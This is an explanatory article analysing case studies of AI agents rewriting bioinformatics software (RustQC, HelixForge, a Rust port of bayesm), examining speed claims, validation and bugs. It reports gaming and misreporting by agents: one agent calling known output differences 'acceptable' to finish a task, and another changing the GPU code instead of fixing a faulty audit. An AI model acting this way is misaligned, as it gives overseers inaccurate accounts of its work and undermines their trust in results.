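RustQC began as a half-serious experiment with dupRadar, one of the tools that most often made the pipeline fail. Ewels asked Claude Code to rewrite it in Rust and left the agent running in the background, with Seqera AI fetching logs and results from a test run. The agent soon produced a package that compiled and gave plausible output. "I did a rust rewrite over lunch", Ewels told his colleagues. Because dupRadar depends on featureCounts, the agent also wrote a fast version of that.

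Ewels then had Seqera AI search the pipeline's logs for other tools worth rewriting. By the end of the first weekend, a beta version covered all fifteen tools. Matching the original outputs took about another month, and version 0.1.0 came out on 1 April 2026. Ewels had tried similar rewrites in 2025 without success, and he attributes this success to better models and better tools around them.

The agents could read the source code of all the original programs, which helped them reproduce undocumented behaviour. In several places they reused the original C libraries instead of translating them. Preseq, for instance, makes its estimates from random samples of the data, and RustQC calls the same C++ random-number generator so that it draws the same samples.

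Accounts of who designed the program differ. In the field report, Ewels describes his role as "domain expert, architect and validator", but Seqera credits Claude with most of the architectural decisions. Both may be fair, because Ewels decided to merge the tools and limited RustQC to the features that nf-core/rnaseq uses, while the agent may have decided how to organise the code. Ewels, who was new to Rust, did not review the code line by line, so the evidence that RustQC was correct came almost entirely from comparing its output with that of the original tools.

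### Running the pipeline twice

Ewels expanded the test harness as the project grew. He started with small tests of single tools, then built a benchmarking pipeline, and finally used nf-core/rnaseq itself. He ran that pipeline once with the original tools and once with RustQC, and compared the files. The workflow software, Nextflow, stores the results of finished steps, so he could test a new version of RustQC without repeating the alignment.

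A companion tool, nf-test, automated the comparison using *snapshots*, which are stored records of a test's expected output. If a later version changes a number, column heading or file name, the test fails and a person has to decide whether the change is right. Comparing RustQC only with snapshots of its own output would miss errors that were there from the start, so Seqera also tests it against reference files from the original R and Python tools whenever someone proposes a code change.

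Snapshots don't work for output that varies from run to run. For this reason, nf-core removed some of Qualimap's report files from the snapshots in version 3.24.0 of the pipeline, according to the release notes.

Slight differences from the original in numbers or formatting were more common in the agents' code than crashes, which were rare. Li and colleagues report that the agent nearly always detected these differences but called them "scientifically valid" or "acceptable" to finish the task. Ewels also had to press the agent to make RustQC stop with an error when a user asked for an unsupported feature, instead of silently returning a wrong answer.

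A bug that causes a small, possibly harmless difference in one sample could affect another sample much more. For example, a bug in how the program handles overlapping genes could have a larger effect on a sample with more of them. A developer who requires an exact match doesn't have to predict these effects. The requirement also suits someone who can't easily read the code and find the cause of a difference.

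Many problems appeared in full-sized samples but not in small test files. Ewels says in the case study that he checked RustQC on public data from several organisms and types of laboratory preparation. But in his April launch post, he wrote that the benchmarks had concentrated on human data and that nobody had formally validated the tool on other organisms. He may have run the extra tests after that post, or run them less thoroughly than the human benchmark.

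### How much faster RustQC is

The headline compares 15 hours and 34 minutes with 14 minutes and 54 seconds on a sample of about 186 million paired-end reads. In minutes:

934 / 14.9 = 62.7

The first number is the sum of the running times of all the separate tasks. The pipeline can run many of them at the same time on different processor cores or machines. With enough machines, the wait is roughly as long as the slowest task, TIN, which takes 9 hours and 45 minutes.

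But most users don't run TIN. nf-core (2022) switched it off by default in version 3.6 of the pipeline, and it is still missing from the default modules in nf-core's *Usage*. Preseq is off by default too, because both tools often fail. The speed-up therefore depends on which tools a laboratory runs and whether they run in parallel:

| Original tools | Time | RustQC is faster by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
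| All, one after another | 15 h 34 min | 62.7 |
| Without TIN, one after another | 5 h 49 min | 23 |
| Without TIN and preseq, one after another | 5 h 10 min | 21 |
| All, fully parallel | 9 h 45 min | 39 |
| Without TIN and preseq, fully parallel | 2 h 14 min | 9 |

The last row uses the time for dupRadar, the slowest of the tools that run by default. A user with plenty of machines and the default settings would wait about a ninth as long for this stage with RustQC. The comparison slightly understates RustQC's advantage, because its 14 minutes and 54 seconds include TIN and preseq, which don't run by default. A laboratory that switches gets both measures for every sample without waiting longer.

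An earlier test on the same sample suggests that the headline 63-fold speedup depends heavily on TIN. In RustQC's *Combined Benchmark*, which tested the beta version on a Mac with ten processor cores, the original tools took about 2 hours and 5 minutes in total and RustQC took about 5 minutes, a 25-fold speedup. TIN took only about 20 minutes on the Mac, compared with nearly ten hours on Amazon's cloud. Without TIN, the speedup is 21-fold on the Mac and 23-fold in the cloud, so TIN accounts for almost all of the difference between 25 and 63.

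Neither set of results explains why TIN was so slow in the cloud. If anything, the Mac should have made the original tools slower, because it ran them through software that imitates a different type of processor. The figure of 23 is therefore a better guide to the computing gain than 63, unless a laboratory runs TIN in the cloud.

Elapsed time also differs from *processor time*, the total time all the cores spend working. RustQC kept an average of 1.74 cores busy for 14.9 minutes, or about 26 minutes of processor time. Seqera doesn't list processor time for the original tools. If each of them used a single core, RustQC reduced processor time by a factor of 36, or 13 without TIN. The reduction would be larger if any of them used several cores.

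This is the more important comparison for a laboratory that pays for computing by the hour. Memory also matters because machines with more of it cost more. RustQC used at most 11.4 gigabytes, slightly more than the 10.2 gigabytes that RSeQC's read_duplication module needed by itself.

### The estimate of millions of hours

Li and colleagues use RustQC to estimate how much processor time faster software could save worldwide. The European Nucleotide Archive, a public database of sequencing data, lists about 1.2 million RNA-sequencing runs submitted in 2025. They calculate that if every run went through basic quality control, replacing the old tools with RustQC would save between 1.2 million and 3.7 million processor hours a year.

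Dividing the total saving by the number of runs gives 1.0 to 3.1 hours per run, far less than the 15.3 hours saved in the headline benchmark. If every run saved 15.3 hours, the total would be about 18 million hours. Li and colleagues don't show how they got the lower numbers. They may have allowed for smaller samples, because few runs contain 186 million reads.

The range of 1.0 to 3.1 hours is plausible on that basis. Without TIN, RustQC saved about 5.6 hours on the large sample. If the saving is proportional to the number of reads, samples of roughly 33 to 103 million reads would save 1.0 to 3.1 hours. With TIN included, samples of 12 to 37 million reads would be enough. Many ordinary RNA experiments fall in these ranges.

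The weaker assumption is that every run would otherwise go through the same fifteen tools. Many laboratories run only a few of them or use faster alternatives, and some of the 1.2 million runs come from single-cell experiments, which usually have their own quality checks. But the archive leaves out private data, and researchers often process a public run more than once. The calculation also uses elapsed times from the benchmark, which equal processor time only if each original tool used one core.

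Even if the estimate is right, the savings are modest. At an assumed five cents per processor-hour, they total between $60,000 and $185,000 a year across all the world's laboratories. A group with a few dozen samples would save a few dollars. It might care more about getting its results the same afternoon and not having to restart failed jobs.

### From "identical" to "near-identical"

Descriptions of how closely RustQC's output matches that of the original tools have varied. The beta's home page had the heading "Identical Results". Seqera's *RustQC Changelog* (2026) describes version 0.1.0's output as "numerically identical". A day after that release, Ewels called the output "near-identical" in the launch post, and Seqera's *Introduction* uses "identical or near-identical". In July, the field report used "numerically equivalent" without giving a tolerance.

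Much of the output seems to match exactly. In the beta test, RustQC and dupRadar agreed on all 820,118 values in dupRadar's main table, which has 13 numbers for each of 63,086 genes. RustQC's gene counts were also identical to those from featureCounts. Its estimates differed from Preseq's by less than 0.1%, so "near-identical" is the most accurate description of the output as a whole.

Ewels also wrote in the launch post that users could switch to RustQC "with zero risk to scientific conclusions". On the same day, Seqera released version 0.1.1, which fixed two errors in the output. One was in the featureCounts summary of how many reads it could assign to genes. The beta test had found an exact match for these totals, so the error either arose later or affected cases the test had not covered. The other was in the histogram of distances between paired reads, where one step left out the last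 bar, for distances beyond the normal range.

Version 0.2.0 followed a week later with two more corrections. RustQC needs a BAM file in which another program has already marked the duplicates. It previously checked the file's header for evidence of this, and now it checks the reads themselves for the marks. The other correction changed the extension of one output file to .log. The snapshots were meant to catch differences like a wrong file name, but the changelog doesn't record who found any of these errors, or how.

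These are ordinary faults for a new program, and Seqera fixed them quickly. They are also unlikely to have changed measurements of gene activity, because the pipeline has used featureCounts only for quality control since version 3.0. An error in RustQC could still lead a laboratory to keep a bad sample or throw out a good one, which can change the conclusions of a small study.

### RustQC in the pipeline today

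nf-core added RustQC to version 3.24.0 of the pipeline in April 2026 as an optional replacement for the separate tools. Users turn it on with a single setting and can go back just as easily. The original tools remain the default.

Li and colleagues' estimate of millions of hours saved assumes universal use of RustQC, which was still labelled "experimental" at the time of the field report. The label appears in the documentation they cite for the estimate, which covers version 3.26.0 of the pipeline. *nf-core/rnaseq* (Patel, Manning and colleagues, 2026) dates that version to 7 May and lists no changes to RustQC. The pipeline has since reached version 3.28.0, according to nf-core's *nfcore/rnaseq Output*, and RustQC may have lost the label by then.

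RustQC's output can also stop matching that of the tools it replaces. Seqera checked it against particular versions, including samtools 1.22.1. If a tool's developers change its output, someone has to notice, update RustQC and compare the two again. The pipeline release that introduced RustQC also moved the pipeline's own samtools steps to version 1.23.1, so those steps already used a newer version than the one RustQC was checked against.

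## Inserting test mutations on graphics processors (HelixForge)

HelixForge inserts known mutations into real sequencing reads. Mamad Ahangari, Varun Goyal and Hassan Masoudi of the company MinosAI built it in about a month with GPT-5.5 Pro and Codex to replace BamSurgeon, the standard program for this task. RustQC had to give the same results as the tools it replaced, but HelixForge's developers wanted different results because they considered some of BamSurgeon's output unrealistic. HelixForge runs on a graphics processor (GPU) and was 60 times as fast as BamSurgeon in their benchmark, though much of the speedup may come from leaving out a slow step.

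### Why variant callers need known answers

Suppose a variant caller reports 95 mutations in a patient's tumour. Nobody can tell how many are real, or how many others the program missed, without a complete list of the tumour's mutations. But if a developer has put 100 mutations into the data, and the caller finds 90 of them plus five others, the developer knows that the caller missed 10 and made five false reports.

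Few human genomes have a reliable list of variants, and such lists are even rarer for tumours. Lee, Ewing and colleagues (2018) used artificial mutations in *Combining accurate tumor genome simulation with crowdsourcing to benchmark somatic structural variant detection* because researchers had no fully characterised tumour genomes.

A tester can simulate all the reads, as HI.SIM does, but a caller may behave differently on real data. Editing real reads instead keeps the machine's errors and the uneven coverage. It also keeps the donor's own variants, so the tester has to know those as well or ignore them.

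### How BamSurgeon inserts one mutation

Suppose 40 reads cover a position where the donor has an A, and the user wants a G there at a frequency of 0.25. BamSurgeon goes through these steps:

1. It counts the reads at the position and skips the mutation if there are too few or too many.
2. It picks 10 of the 40 reads and changes their A to a G.
3. It writes the edited reads to a temporary file, and an aligner such as BWA-MEM finds their place in the genome again.
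4. It checks that the aligner returned as many reads as it received, and that coverage at the position hasn't fallen too far.
5. It puts the realigned reads back into the BAM file in place of the originals and adds the mutation to the answer key.

Two general toolkits, Picard and samtools, convert and sort the files along the way. BamSurgeon starts this chain of programs again for every mutation.

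Realigning the edited reads imitates what happens to real reads with mutations, which go through the same process. A changed letter can make a read fit another part of the genome better, and an aligner may not recognise an insertion near the end of a read.

### The mark in mapping quality

Realignment also gives each edited read a new mapping quality, a score for the aligner's confidence in the read's position. Li and colleagues report that these scores cluster, distinguishing the edited reads from their neighbours. For example, if the donor's file came from an aligner whose highest score is 70, and BWA-MEM's is 60, a group of 60s among 70s would reveal the mutation. A variant caller trained on such data could learn to rely on the 60s and then fail on data from real patients.

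The MinosAI group found the mark on essentially all of BamSurgeon's edited reads. That share would be surprisingly high if the same aligner and settings had produced the original file. *Bazam*, a paper on a tool for realigning reads, describes a test in which only 1.7% of reads changed position when the reference genome and settings stayed the same. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because mapping quality can change without a change of position. A mismatch between aligners still seems a likely cause, but the case study doesn't name the aligner that produced the donor's file.

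The small number of reads in each realignment may contribute. BWA-MEM estimates the usual distance between paired reads from the reads it receives. A log in the forum post *BWA mem skip orientation RF/RR as there are not enough pairs* shows that it skips this estimate for an orientation with too few pairs. With only a few edited reads, it might therefore treat a pair differently than it did with the whole sample.

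If mismatched aligners are the main cause, a user could remove much of the mark by realigning the whole donor file with BWA-MEM before using BamSurgeon. The benchmark didn't test this.

### Repairing the old workflow first

The MinosAI group did not start with the GPU. The agents first worked on the existing BamSurgeon workflow and looked for ways in which its output was unrealistic or inconsistent. They found several:

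- Picard overwrote the read groups, which are labels that record the sequencing run each read came from.
- Tags that describe how a read differs from the reference genome were out of date after an edit.
- All mutations had the same frequency, and the insertions and deletions were too uniform.
- The workflow had no explicit checks of coverage or of the balance between the two DNA strands.

Some of these look more like settings choices than defects in BamSurgeon. *github.com/mgbpm/biofx-workflows/BamsurgeonWorkflow*, a packaged version of the program, uses a default frequency of 0.5 but accepts a different one for each mutation. It also has a setting that limits how much coverage may change.

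The repairs gave the group a stable reference version that ran on ordinary processors. The group then measured which stages were slow and had the agents replace those with GPU code. A GPU performs the same operation on thousands of pieces of data at once, which suits edits that don't depend on each other. The new engine, written in C++ and Nvidia's CUDA system, edits reads where they are in the file and never realigns them.

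After each major change, the group ran the old and new versions with the same mutations and the same *seed*, the starting number for a random-number generator. The same seed produces the same random choices, so a difference in output points to the code change. Ahangari and colleagues call this comparison the most useful thing they built. They also kept design notes in the repository so that a new session, or a newer model, could continue the work.

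People chose this order. Without direction, the agents tended to drift into local improvements or unnecessary complexity. The group also had experienced geneticists review the results, because some formally valid files had patterns that a geneticist would recognise as artificial.

### The benchmark

The final comparison used reads from HG005, a donor whose genome the Genome in a Bottle consortium has studied in detail. Both programs inserted 100 substitutions and five insertions or deletions into the same 10 million letters of chromosome 20. HelixForge ran on an Nvidia H200. These are averages per run:

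| Measure | BamSurgeon | HelixForge |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 1,609.6 s | 27.0 s |
| Editing | 1,556.9 s | 15.8 s |
| Everything else | 52.7 s | 11.2 s |
| Error in mutation frequency | 0.076 | 0.034 |
| Correlation of requested and observed frequency, insertions and deletions | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Requested mutations confirmed | 99.7% | 100% |
| Reads with the realignment mark | about 1,971 | about 0.4 |

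HelixForge was 59.6 times as fast overall and 98.6 times as fast at editing. Li and colleagues prefer the editing figure because both programs share the finalisation work. But the time spent outside editing also fell, from 52.7 to 11.2 seconds, so some of that work must have differed or run under different conditions. If the work outside editing had still taken 52.7 seconds, HelixForge would have needed 68.5 seconds in total and been about 23 times as fast.

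It is also unclear whether "BamSurgeon" in the benchmark means the original program or the group's repaired version. The case study doesn't give the number of runs, and the tests don't cover the larger structural and copy-number changes that HelixForge can also insert.

### How much the GPU contributed

BamSurgeon edited about 2,000 reads per run, or 19 for each mutation. It took almost 15 seconds per mutation, far longer than a processor needs to change 19 letters. Most of that time probably went into starting programs, loading BWA-MEM's large index of the human genome and rewriting files. HelixForge avoids realigning reads repeatedly, and a program on an ordinary processor could do the same.

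*SomatoSim* (Hawari, Hong and Biesecker, 2021) describes a tool that inserts substitutions without realigning the reads. On a test list of 190 positions, it took about 44 seconds and BamSurgeon took about 56 minutes, so SomatoSim was about 76 times as fast without a GPU. This shows that leaving out realignment can produce a gain of this size by itself. It doesn't show that SomatoSim would beat HelixForge, because the data and settings differed from the HelixForge benchmark and SomatoSim doesn't insert or delete letters. To measure the GPU's contribution, the MinosAI group would have needed to run their new method on an ordinary processor as well.

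The case study also gives no purchase price, rental price or energy use for either side of the comparison, although an H200 is an expensive processor.

### From one region to 3,200 genomes

The MinosAI group estimated the time for a whole genome by multiplying the time for one region by 310, the number of such regions in 3.1 billion letters. This gives 5.8 days for BamSurgeon and 2.3 hours for HelixForge. On eight H200s in parallel, HelixForge averaged 3.6 seconds per region, so a whole genome would take 19 minutes.

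These estimates assume that every region behaves like the one on chromosome 20, although some parts of the genome have far more repeats. They also assume about 32,550 mutations per genome, and BamSurgeon's time depends heavily on that number. At 15 seconds each, BamSurgeon would need about 17 hours to insert 4,000 mutations, plus the time to write the finished file, which Lee and colleagues put at several hours for a deeply sequenced genome.

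The group projects that a collection of 3,200 genomes would take 51 years with BamSurgeon, ten months on one H200 and six weeks on eight. The 51 years assume a single worker, but BamSurgeon can handle many mutations at once, and *Comparative Evaluation of Mutect2, Strelka2, and FreeBayes for Somatic SNV Detection* describes a run with 60 processes. The regions are independent, so 60 workers could in principle finish the collection in about ten months, the same as one H200. At the 4 gigabytes per thread that Lee and colleagues list, they would need roughly 240 gigabytes of memory, which a large server has.

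### Accurate frequencies and realistic reads

HelixForge's observed frequencies were closer to the requested ones than BamSurgeon's, which is useful for users who want exact control. But the observed frequencies of real mutations vary by chance. If a person has a mutation on one of two chromosome copies and 30 reads cover the position, the observed frequency differs from 0.5 by about 0.07 on average. BamSurgeon's average error of 0.076 is close to this natural variation, so HelixForge's data may look too regular unless the user builds the variation into the requested frequencies.

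BamSurgeon did worst on insertions and deletions, some of which almost disappeared from the output. This is probably partly a weakness of the program, since the packaged workflow recommends making deletions with the script for larger structural changes instead. But an aligner can also misplace real reads that contain an insertion or deletion, and a caller has to handle those errors. HelixForge puts the change in the right place every time, which could make its test data too easy.

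Substitutions are less of a problem. Hawari and colleagues found that over 99.5% of their edited reads returned to the same position when realigned. They warn that the remaining reads may matter in regions that closely resemble other parts of the genome, where variant callers also tend to perform poorly.

The measure of the realignment mark can't detect this problem, because a program that never realigns its reads should score close to zero even if the reads are unrealistic in other ways. A better test would compare how variant callers perform on inserted mutations and on real ones with similar coverage and frequency. The case study reports no results from any variant caller. Lee and colleagues ran four callers on BamSurgeon's structural variants and checked that the callers' ranking stayed much the same with another aligner and another cell line.

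### A faulty audit and a silent error

Reads come from both strands of the DNA, and a real mutation normally appears on both. Some callers treat a mutation that appears on only one strand as suspect, so the MinosAI group added an audit of strand balance. An early version *downsampled* the data (checked only some of the reads), so it reported a problem that did not exist. The agent responded by changing the GPU code instead of fixing the audit.

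Downsampling can easily have this effect. Suppose a mutation is on 20 reads, ten from each strand, and an audit keeps four at random. About 9% of the time, all four will come from the same strand and the balanced mutation will look one-sided. Running the audit on the donor's unedited variants would have helped expose the fault, because those would have failed too.

A second error was that early code for insertions and deletions didn't fully handle overlapping edits, and the resulting genomes looked plausible but were wrong. The case study doesn't give an example, but a short read shows what can happen. In ACGTTGCACT, which starts at position 1, the first edit deletes positions 3 to 5 and leaves ACGCACT. The second edit should change the G originally at position 6, which is now the third letter. A program that still counts to the sixth letter changes the C originally at position 9 instead.

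The file would still be valid, but the answer key would list a mutation at position 6. A caller that correctly reported position 9 would be scored as having made one false report and missed one mutation, and its developer might look for a bug that isn't there.

The group now requires HelixForge to stop with a clear error when it can't make an edit safely. SomatoSim avoids the problem by never editing the same read twice, but it runs out of suitable reads. When Hawari and colleagues asked it for 10,000 mutations among about 160,000 positions, it could insert only around 60% of the mutations.

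### What outsiders can check

HelixForge's source code is proprietary. Academic researchers can use the program for non-commercial work through a website or a programming interface, but they can't run it on their own machines. Because BamSurgeon is open source, keeping HelixForge closed departs from the principle that rewrites of open tools should be open.

The hosted service allows some independent tests. A researcher could request a set of mutations, count them in the output, compare the mapping qualities with those of nearby reads, and run several variant callers. But nobody outside the company can read the code to see which combinations of edits it rejects, or time it on other hardware. The case study doesn't link to the repaired BamSurgeon workflow or the comparison scripts, so outsiders can't repeat the benchmark exactly.

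Hospitals that aren't allowed to upload patient genomes can't test the service on their own data, and the academic offer doesn't cover companies that develop variant callers. Both groups can use open alternatives, including BamSurgeon, SomatoSim and VarForge. VarForge is a Rust program for generating cancer test data, and *varforge 0.2.0* lists it under the permissive MIT licence.

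## Rewriting and extending a Bayesian statistics package (bayesm)

Bayesm fits statistical models of how people choose between products. Andrew Bai of the University of Chicago and Andrew Ho, who also ran the HI.SIM project, had GPT-5.2 rewrite the package in Rust with little guidance. The new version, bayesm-rs, was 2.31 to 9.51 times as fast on their main dataset and passed their test, which compared averages. They then had agents add two extensions, which gave plausible results at first but contained errors that comparing averages mostly missed.

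Peter Rossi published bayesm in 2005 and still maintains it. Bai and Ho rewrote it separately because the original was stable and they did not want to leave Rossi with unfamiliar code to maintain. They also thought few other packages relied on it, although 53 packages and 378 scripts use it, according to R-universe's *bayesm* page.

### From camera choices to a posterior distribution

The main test used a survey about digital cameras. According to R Documentation's *Conjoint Survey Data for Digital Cameras*, each of 332 respondents completed 16 tasks, choosing one of four cameras or none in each. The data exclude people who always chose the same brand, always chose the most expensive camera, always answered "none" or seemed to answer at random.

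The model gives each person a coefficient for every feature, such as the brand or the price. A camera's utility *u* is the sum of the coefficients for its features, and the chance of choosing it is e^u divided by the sum of e^u over all five options. If one camera has a utility of 1 and the other four options have 0, the person chooses that camera about 40% of the time.

Sixteen choices are too few to estimate one person's coefficients well. A *hierarchical* model therefore assumes that everyone's coefficients come from a common distribution, which it estimates at the same time. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021), a study that used a similar survey, writes a simple version like this:

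β_h ~ N(Δ′z_h, V_β)

Here β_h holds the coefficients of person *h*, and z_h holds the person's characteristics, such as age. The matrix Δ converts these characteristics into expected coefficients. The covariance matrix V_β describes how much people's coefficients differ from these expected values, and which preferences tend to occur together.

A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the unknown values before anyone looks at the data. It then gives more weight to values that make the observed choices more likely. Suppose a person is equally likely to be very or only slightly sensitive to price, and their 16 choices are four times as likely under high sensitivity as under low sensitivity. The probability of high sensitivity is then 80%. The mean of the updated distribution, called the *posterior*, serves as an estimate, and its standard deviation measures the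 uncertainty.

### Sampling with a Markov chain

With thousands of unknown coefficients, a program can't calculate the whole posterior directly. But it can calculate how much more probable one set of values is than another, which is enough for *Markov chain Monte Carlo*. The program starts with one set of values and repeatedly proposes a small random change. If the new values are more probable, it moves to them. If they are half as probable, it moves half the time and otherwise stays where it is. The program discards the draws from a warm-up period. After that, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, and the average of its draws approaches the posterior mean.

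Successive draws resemble each other, so 1,000 of them contain less information than 1,000 independent ones. The *effective sample size* (ESS) measures how much less. If ρ_t is the correlation between draws *t* steps apart, then *N* draws have an effective size of

N / (1 + 2(ρ_1 + ρ_2 + ρ_3 + …))

If the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring draws, 0.81 between draws two steps apart, and so on, the sum is 9 and the denominator is 19, so 80,000 draws are worth about 4,200 independent ones.

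A chain can also get stuck in one part of the posterior. To detect this, researchers run several chains from different starting points and calculate *R-hat*, which compares the variation between chains with the variation inside them. For long chains, it is roughly

R-hat = √(1 + variance of the chain means / average variance within a chain)

R-hat is close to 1 when chains agree. If two chains each have a variance of 1 but means of −0.5 and 0.5, the variance of the means is 0.5 and R-hat is 1.22.

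*Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019) recommends at least four chains, an R-hat below 1.01 and an ESS above 400. An older R-hat limit of 1.1 was too lenient because R-hat could fall below it well before the chains converged. The paper also separates *bulk ESS*, for the centre of the distribution, from *tail ESS*, for the 5% and 95% points. Bai and Ho adopted these limits for the extensions.

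Both statistics show whether chains have settled, but not whether they have settled on the right distribution, because a program with a wrong formula can still sample efficiently from the wrong posterior.

### Told to "continue"

The developers first prompted GPT-5.2 to rewrite bayesm in Rust, check for exact or statistical parity on synthetic tests, and keep speed in mind. They then mostly typed "continue" until the model reported that it had finished. The functions are largely independent, so the agent could port them one at a time. The developers then asked for optimisations, again mostly by telling it to continue. The whole rewrite took less than five hours of an engineer's time.

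The agent achieved part of the speedup by replacing direct matrix inversion with Cholesky methods, which split a matrix into triangular factors and solve the equations with less computation. It also removed setup overhead, reused memory and reduced data transfer between R and the compiled code.

The agent was poor at setting priorities. It kept looking for tiny gains in one function while much easier gains remained in others, until a person redirected it. It also used different benchmarks for the Rust code and its R and Python interfaces, so the results were not comparable. The developers had to tell it to use the same ones.

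Li and colleagues give these running times for the camera data:

| Draws | Original | Rewrite, one thread | Rewrite, eight threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 146.4 s | 63.3 s (2.31×) | 33.6 s (4.35×) |
| 200,000 | 564.4 s | 208.5 s (2.71×) | 59.3 s (9.51×) |

The 9.51-fold speedup combines two improvements. Better code made the program 2.71 times as fast, and using eight threads instead of one made it another 3.5 times as fast. The speedup also depends on a slowdown in the original program, which took almost four times as long to produce twice as many draws. If its time had only doubled, the speedup would have been about 4.9. The case study doesn't explain the slowdown.

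Four other functions ran 2.48 to 5.83 times as fast on one thread. The developers also repeated a published study of targeted pricing with smartphone coupons in a third to a half of the original time. The case study separately mentions a camera benchmark from the textbook *Bayesian Statistics and Marketing*, but judging by its speedups of 2.7 and 9.51, this appears to be the 200,000-draw run in the table.

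### What a test of means can miss

Bai and Ho's rule allowed each population mean to differ from the original's by at most 0.25 posterior standard deviations. The largest gaps on the camera data, in the same units, were:

| Draws | One thread | Eight threads |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.177 | 0.043 |
| 200,000 | 0.237 | 0.049 |

A gap of 0.25 does little harm by itself. If a normal posterior shifts by that much, its 95% interval still covers about 94% of the correct distribution. But 0.237 is larger than chance would normally produce with well-converged chains. If two correct programs each have an ESS of 400, their means should differ by about √(2/400), or 0.07 standard deviations. The single-thread gap also grew when the number of draws doubled, whereas random error should shrink. The chains may have had an ESS much lower than 400 (the case study doesn't report ESS for these runs), or the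 programs may differ slightly. The small gaps with eight threads make a serious error in the means unlikely.

A more important weakness is that the rule checks only means. Suppose the original estimates a price coefficient of −2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its 95% interval runs from about −3 to −1. A faulty rewrite with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1 would give an interval from about −2.2 to −1.8. It would pass because the gap between the means is zero, but its users would be far too confident in the estimate.

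The rule can also miss errors in V_β. The mean price coefficient is −2 whether every customer has a coefficient of −2 or half have −3 and half have −1. A company that wants to offer discounts only to price-sensitive customers needs to distinguish between these two cases.

### The inverted scale

The first extension added *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC), which bayesm had never offered. HMC treats the current parameter values as the position of an object sliding over a landscape whose lowest points are the most probable values. For each draw, it gives the object a random push, follows its path in small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point. The slope of the landscape guides the path, so the object can travel much further than with random steps. A variant, the *No-U-Turn Sampler* (NUTS), chooses the path length automatically.

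At each step, the program updates every parameter's position:

q_i ← q_i + ε s_i p_i

Parameter *i* has value q_i and momentum p_i. All parameters share the step size ε, but each has its own scale s_i. Together, the scales form a matrix. Neal (2012), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, writes the scale as 1/m_i, where m_i is the parameter's "mass", and draws the initial momentum with variance m_i. A typical first step therefore has length ε√s_i.

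The best scale is the parameter's posterior variance, as Betancourt (2017) explains in *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*. The program estimates this variance during warm-up. Scaling by the variance makes each step proportional to the parameter's standard deviation, so the sampler crosses wide and narrow distributions at the same rate. The agent's code returned 1 divided by the variance instead.

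If one parameter has a standard deviation of 0.9 and another has 0.1, the narrower one can limit ε for both, because the path becomes unstable if a step exceeds two standard deviations of any parameter. The table gives a typical step as a multiple of each parameter's standard deviation.

| Scale | Wide parameter's step | Narrow parameter's step | Largest stable ε | Wide parameter's step at that ε |
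|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance (correct) | ε | ε | 2 | 2 |
| 1 for both | 1.1ε | 10ε | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| 1/variance (the error) | 1.2ε | 100ε | 0.02 | 0.025 |

The error makes the result worse than using no scaling at all. ε has to be tiny to keep the narrow parameter stable, so the wide parameter needs about 40 steps to move one standard deviation and hardly changes from draw to draw. The narrow parameter's steps are still large for its width, so they can overshoot the centre.

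This happened with rnegbinRw, which models counts such as the number of purchases. The posterior of one parameter, log_alpha, was about nine times as wide as the others. During the run, log_alpha barely moved, while the narrow parameters jumped from one side of their posteriors to the other. With 16,000 draws per chain, NUTS had an R-hat of 1.018 and a bulk ESS of only 224 for log_alpha.

The developers confirmed the cause in two ways. They plotted the learned scales against the true posterior variances, and every point lay on the curve for 1/variance. They also ran the sampler without the learned scales. It could then take steps about 30 times as large, and with 4,000 draws its worst R-hat fell from 1.071 to 1.013.

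This mistake is easy to make because the function was named inv_mass, for "inverse mass". Mass is already the inverse of the variance, so inverse mass is the variance itself, and the agent inverted it one time too many. Published advice has also been inconsistent. *Hyper-efficient model-independent Bayesian method for the analysis of pulsar timing data* (2012) describes one recommendation to set the mass to the variance and another to set it to its inverse. The model may have seen both in its training data, although nothing in the case study shows that this caused the error.

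### Why other models passed

The same error was active when the developers tested the new samplers on hierarchical choice models with four and eight coefficients. Both samplers converged, and their means differed from the reference by less than 0.1 standard deviations. With eight coefficients, HMC produced 1.83 times as many effective draws per second as the standard sampler, and NUTS 1.45 times as many.

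All the parameters in these models had roughly the same width. If each has a standard deviation of 0.1, the error makes every step 100 times too large. The program automatically reduces ε by a factor of 100, which corrects the steps for all the parameters. *Fast optimal CMB power spectrum estimation with Hamiltonian sampling* (2007) likewise notes that the choice of mass matters little when widths are similar but a great deal when they vary.

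The developers had added the new samplers to five functions. Four met the rule on means before any correction, and the problem appeared only in rnegbinRw. For three of the four, the developers found no advantage over the standard samplers and concluded that this was expected from theory. The inverted scale could have contributed to the poor speed, but the corrected results for these three functions include the ESS and no running times, so they don't show whether it did.

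After the developers corrected the scale, NUTS converged for rnegbinRw, with a worst R-hat of 1.001. Its means were within 0.10 standard deviations of the reference, and it produced 1.89 times as many effective draws per second as the standard sampler.

HMC's reported advantage of 5.2 times needs more caution because its draws still alternated around the mean, which makes neighbouring draws negatively correlated. If the correlations are −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on, the denominator in the ESS formula is one third, which gives three times as many effective draws as real ones. Alternating draws estimate a mean well because their errors cancel, but they estimate the width of a distribution less well, as Vehtari and colleagues point out. The developers limited the bulk ESS to the actual number of draws, 64,000. HMC's worst tail ESS was only 987, compared with 2,776 for the standard sampler, so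 a researcher interested in the ends of an interval may gain nothing from HMC.

### Simulation-based calibration

The NUTS code also built its paths incorrectly. A sampler has to choose a point on the path with the right probability and be able to make the reverse move with the right probability, or it visits some values too often. The case study doesn't describe the exact mistake.

The inverted scale had slowed the sampler, but it would still have reached the right posterior eventually. The path error made NUTS converge to the wrong distribution, so the convergence statistics looked fine. In the four-coefficient test, NUTS had a worst R-hat of 1.001 and a worst bulk ESS of 5,123, compared with 1.009 and 569 for the correct reference sampler.

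The developers found the error with *simulation-based calibration*, a method that Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) describe in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*. It works as follows:

1. Draw a "true" parameter value from the prior.
2. Use the model to simulate a dataset from that value.
3. Run the sampler on the simulated data, and keep enough well-spaced draws to make them nearly independent.
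4. Count how many of the draws are smaller than the true value. This count is the true value's *rank*.
5. Repeat the process hundreds of times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

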